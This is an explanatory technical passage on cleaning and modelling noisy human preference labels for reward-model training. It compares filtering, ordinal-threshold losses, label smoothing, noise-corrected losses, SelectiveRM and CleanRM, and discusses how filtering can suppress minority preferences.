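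Reversing the rejected labels added 4 points when people had guided the filter but only 0.3 when the filter was automatic. Presumably the automatic filter rejected too many correct labels, which became wrong when reversed.

The information and tools the annotators had also mattered. Showing them only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's score from 71.0 to 71.4. Adding the AI-written notes raised it to 72.1, and allowing search engines and AI assistants raised it to 74.2. The three conditions used different pairs, which alone could change a score by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain of 0.4 may be luck, but the last gain of 2.1 is too large for that. A developer choosing between a second official and a way for the first one to check the flood-barrier costs should probably choose the latter.

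The cleaned data still contain mistakes. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. For a filter made from two older reward models, the figures were 71% and 60%.

### Keeping degrees of preference and ties

A developer who has collected several votes on a pair can train on the vote shares rather than a single winner. If three of five officials prefer Memo A, the loss can be −0.6 log sigmoid(*d*) − 0.4 log sigmoid(−*d*), where *d* is A's score minus B's. This loss is lowest when sigmoid(*d*) is 0.6, which gives a score difference of 0.41. Training on the majority label would keep pushing the scores apart.

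The margin and scaled losses described earlier also use degrees of preference, but the developer must decide in advance how much more "much better" should count than "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues have the reward model learn this from the data. They divide the range of possible score differences into seven bands, one for each label from "much worse" through "tie" to "much better". Six thresholds separate the bands, and training adjusts the thresholds along with the scores.

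The probability of a label is the chance that *d*, plus random noise from a logistic distribution, falls in that label's band. For a band between thresholds *a* and *b*, this is

*P*(label) = sigmoid(*b* − *d*) − sigmoid(*a* − *d*).

Suppose training has put the thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3. The model would then predict:

| Label for Memo A | *d* = 0 | *d* = 1 | *d* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 5% | 12% | 50% |
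| Better | 13% | 26% | 32% |
| Slightly better | 20% | 24% | 11% |
| Tie | 24% | 20% | 5% |
| Worse, to any degree | 38% | 18% | 3% |

The loss is the negative log of the probability given to the actual label. For "slightly better", it is lowest in the middle of that band, at *d* = 1. If the model scores such a pair 3 points apart, training pushes the scores closer together, which the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss never does. For a tie, the loss is lowest at *d* = 0. The method also needs a penalty on large thresholds. Without one, a model that put every pair in the right band could keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores and thresholds by the same factor.

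With clean labels from HelpSteer2, a Llama reward model trained this way made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for the ordinary loss. When it was wrong, it scored the worse answer higher by an average of 0.50 points, versus 3.83 with the ordinary loss. The penalty on thresholds also keeps all the scores close together, so the difference in margins overstates the improvement. Dividing each model's margins on its errors by its typical score difference would give a fairer comparison.

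The advantage over other losses that use degrees of preference is less consistent. Across three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks, the version with symmetric thresholds beat the margin, scaled and soft-label losses in 7 of 12 comparisons. On held-out pairs, it predicted the degree of preference to within one level of the label 72.5% of the time, compared with at most 48.7% for thresholds fitted to an already trained reward model.

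### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

When each pair has just one label, a developer can still allow for the chance that it is wrong. Label smoothing treats every label as correct with probability 1 − *e* and wrong with probability *e*. Writing *L*(*d*) for the ordinary loss, −log sigmoid(*d*), with *d* now the labelled winner's score minus the loser's, the smoothed loss is

(1 − *e*)*L*(*d*) + *eL*(−*d*).

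Its slope is sigmoid(*d*) − (1 − *e*), which is zero when *d* = ln((1 − *e*)/*e*). At a 20% error rate, the target score difference is ln 4, or 1.386. Training raises the difference when it is below this target and lowers it when it is above.

Label smoothing stops the model from becoming too confident about any one label, but it doesn't correct the wrong labels. In the previous section's example, flipping 20% of the labels at random cut a memo's win rate from 90% to 74%. Smoothing mixes in another 20% of reversed labels, so the model's target becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.74, or about 64%.

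*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) makes the same criticism of smoothing in more general terms and proposes a loss that subtracts the effect of the flips:

*L̃*(*d*) = [(1 − *e*)*L*(*d*) − *eL*(−*d*)] / (1 − 2*e*).

To see why it works, suppose *d* is the score difference in favour of the correct winner. The label is right with probability 1 − *e*, giving a loss of *L̃*(*d*), and wrong with probability *e*, giving *L̃*(−*d*). In the average weighted by these probabilities, the *L*(−*d*) terms cancel and the *L*(*d*) terms add up to [(1 − *e*)² − *e*²]*L*(*d*)/(1 − 2*e*), which simplifies to *L*(*d*), the loss with a correct label.

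| Loss used on labels with 20% flipped | Win rate the model aims for | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74% | 1.05 |
| Smoothed | 64% | 0.59 |
| Corrected | 90% | 2.20 |

The correction is right only on average. For a single labelled pair at a 20% error rate, the corrected push is 1.33 − sigmoid(*d*), which never falls below 0.33. A large model that can memorize individual labels may therefore keep pushing scores apart, including on the mislabelled pairs.

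The developer also has to know the error rate. If the true rate is 10% but the developer enters 20%, the memo that should win 90% of the time wins in 82% of the labels. The correction turns this into (0.82 − 0.2)/0.6, or 103%. No score difference can produce a probability above 100%, so training pushes the scores apart without limit. If the developer enters a rate that is too low, the formula corrects only some of the damage, and if they enter 50%, it divides by zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives 5% to 20% as the usual range of error rates, while the studies that Gao and colleagues collected suggested 20% to 40%.

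Correcting every pair for the average error rate overcorrects obvious pairs and undercorrects close ones, even if the average is accurate. Suppose labellers err on 5% of obvious pairs and 35% of close ones, and the developer corrects both for the average of 20%. An obvious winner that should win 95% of the time gets a target of 118%, and a close winner that should win 60% of the time gets a target of 55%.

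*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* tested these losses on chatbots trained with DPO. The researchers flipped 10% to 30% of the labels and compared each chatbot with one trained on the unflipped labels, so a win rate of 50% would mean a full recovery. Ordinary DPO averaged 40.7%, smoothing 36.8%, and the correction 45.3%, although the researchers gave the correction the true flip rate. The paper's own method, which gives suspicious pairs less weight, scored between 53% and 55%. Because it scored above 50%, the method must also have helped with something other than the deliberate flips, such as mistakes in the original labels.

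### Estimating which labels are wrong

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate error rate for each pair in DPO. A pair with a low estimated chance of being mislabelled trains the model almost normally. An ambiguous pair, with an estimated chance of 50%, has no effect, and above 50% a pair can push the model in the opposite direction.

SelectiveRM, by Pan and colleagues, instead looks for labels that disagree with the model's predictions for similar texts. It uses labels that call a single document good or bad. At each training step it does the following:

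1. It computes the cost of matching each labelled document to each of the model's current predictions. The cost is the squared distance between the two documents' embeddings plus the loss between the label and the prediction.
2. It finds the cheapest overall matching, but only for a chosen share of the documents.
3. It updates the model using the matched documents and ignores the rest.

Suppose someone has labelled a memo "bad" although the model predicts "good" for several nearly identical memos. The method penalizes matching it to one of those because the label differs from the prediction, and to an unrelated bad memo because the text differs. The memo will probably stay unmatched, in which case its label doesn't affect that update. The method works best when the share of examples it matches is about equal to the share labelled correctly, so the developer still needs a rough estimate of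 how many labels are wrong.

In a later paper, Pan and colleagues describe CleanRM, which uses a small set of carefully checked labels. A small network estimates two error rates for each document, the chance *μ* that a good document was labelled bad and the chance *ν* that a bad one was labelled good. With the label *r* coded as 1 for good and 0 for bad, the estimate of the true label is

(*r* − *ν*) / (1 − *μ* − *ν*).

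CleanRM adjusts the network to make the joint distribution of these estimates and the documents' embeddings as close as possible to that of the checked labels and their documents' embeddings. It then trains the reward model with a version of the corrected loss that uses each document's own *μ* and *ν*. If both equal *e* for every document, this loss reduces to the formula in the previous subsection.

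The researchers tested both methods on three datasets in which they had flipped some of the labels. The chance of a flip varied between documents. CleanRM was also given the original versions of 5% of the training labels. The table shows *R*², the share of the variation in the original test labels that each reward model explained. A negative value means the model's predictions were worse than always predicting the average.

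| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all documents | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM loses most of its gain when it uses a single error rate, which supports the objection to uniform corrections. CleanRM had the best *R*² of more than 20 methods, but SelectiveRM had a lower mean absolute error on two of the three datasets.

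The gains carried over to reinforcement learning. On the safety test HarmBench, a Qwen3-8B chatbot scored 0.665 when trained with the ordinary reward model, 0.727 with SelectiveRM's, and 0.794 with CleanRM's.

Neither method works directly on contrast pairs, and Pan and colleagues leave extending CleanRM to pairs for future work. SelectiveRM also assumes that correct labels match those of similar documents. If officials consistently overrate long memos, their wrong labels will match each other, and a careful official's correct label will differ from the rest. CleanRM could correct this bias only if the people who check the clean labels don't share it.

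### What the filters throw away

The main objection to cleaning labels is that an unusual label isn't necessarily a mistake. It may come from someone with a minority view, or from the only judge who noticed a subtle fault. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that how a developer combines conflicting labels determines which interpretations a model learns about.

Voting can hide a minority view. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of labellers who split 60–40 between direct answers and answers with caveats. A majority of three randomly chosen labellers picks the direct answer 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it about 98% of the time. More votes make the label look more certain, although people are as divided as before.

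*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found a similar effect in a dataset where three people judged whether each post was hateful or merely offensive. Models trained on the majority's labels were overconfident about the posts people had disagreed on. The evidence comes from one dataset and one family of models, and the paper only hypothesizes that the effect extends to reward models.

The Skywork filters are open to this objection. The annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any whose winner they couldn't determine. The researchers acknowledge that their guidelines may miss minority preferences and that some of the discarded pairs were neither wrong nor useless.

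*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model for a cultural minority by scoring that group's pairs with a general reward model and keeping only the pairs where that model disagrees with the group's preferences. This leaves between a third and a half of the data. Skywork's filter does the reverse and would treat many of these disagreements as errors.

Keeping only disagreements also raises the share of labels that are real mistakes. Suppose the group's true preferences differ from the general model's on 30% of pairs, and 10% of the group's labels are mistakes. The method keeps the 27% of pairs that show a real difference and the 7% where a mistake created a false one. About a fifth of the kept labels are then wrong, twice the original rate. Checking the kept pairs again would be well worth the effort, since they are only about a third of the total.

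Like the other filters described earlier, Skywork's can discard correct labels on hard pairs or reverse them. The project's first stage avoids this by relabelling pairs similar to those the model gets wrong.

Reversing the rejected labels improved the reward model in every round, which is the strongest evidence for filtering. If most rejected pairs had been hard cases or reflected valuable minority views, reversing their labels should have made the model worse. But as the Skywork researchers noticed, the benchmarks consist mainly of pairs with a clear winner, so a model could stop reflecting a minority's preferences without scoring lower. The case for filtering is therefore good for factual questions, code and mathematics, but much weaker for matters of taste or values.

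Leaving every dispute in the data also causes problems. In early experiments, the Skywork researchers found that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to rely on features such as text format. Stating which preference each pair was meant to reflect helped to prevent this, though the researchers give no figures and describe the finding as under-studied.

### Rewriting the goal, keeping the split or discarding the pair

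That finding suggests a developer should check the goal before blaming the judges. If a vague goal caused the dispute, the developer can write a separate goal for each reader the officials had in mind and ask for new labels. A disputed pair may then become a goal-reversal pair with two clear labels. For the dataset *Omni-Reward* (2025), annotators wrote a criterion for each comparison and then chose the better output. The researchers removed 23% of the samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators couldn't agree. Rewriting the vague criteria might have saved some of the 23%.

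If the goal is clear and people still disagree, the developer needs to know whether someone made a slip. Three votes aren't enough to tell. If each judge errs 20% of the time, three judges will split two to one on 48% of pairs, even if every pair has a right answer. If opinion is evenly divided, they will split on 75% of pairs, which is too close to 48% to settle any single case. Ten judges give a better indication. They split 6–4 or closer on 12% of pairs when they only make slips, at the same 20% rate, but on 66% when opinion is evenly divided. Ten labels per pair would be too expensive for a whole dataset, but the developer can collect them for a sample to learn which kinds of pair are truly disputed.

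For those pairs, the developer should keep the vote split and train on the proportions. Keeping each person's labels also helps, because an average can't show whether the housing officials consistently disagree with the finance officials. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) urges developers to publish individual labels for this reason, and HelpSteer2 now includes them. If two groups differ consistently, the developer can name the reader's priorities in the goal instead of averaging the groups' labels.

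Discarding a pair makes sense when its label would teach the model nothing about the goal. The Skywork annotators found pairs in which the user had asked a vague question and both answers were requests for clarification, worded slightly differently. Such a pair could be labeled a tie if the model scores the two answers far apart, but otherwise it can be discarded.

Before deleting the discarded pairs, the developer can have a few careful judges relabel a random sample of them without seeing the original labels. If the judges often confirm the original labels, the filter is removing examples the evaluator needs, especially if the confirmed labels come mostly from one group of officials or concern one kind of flaw.
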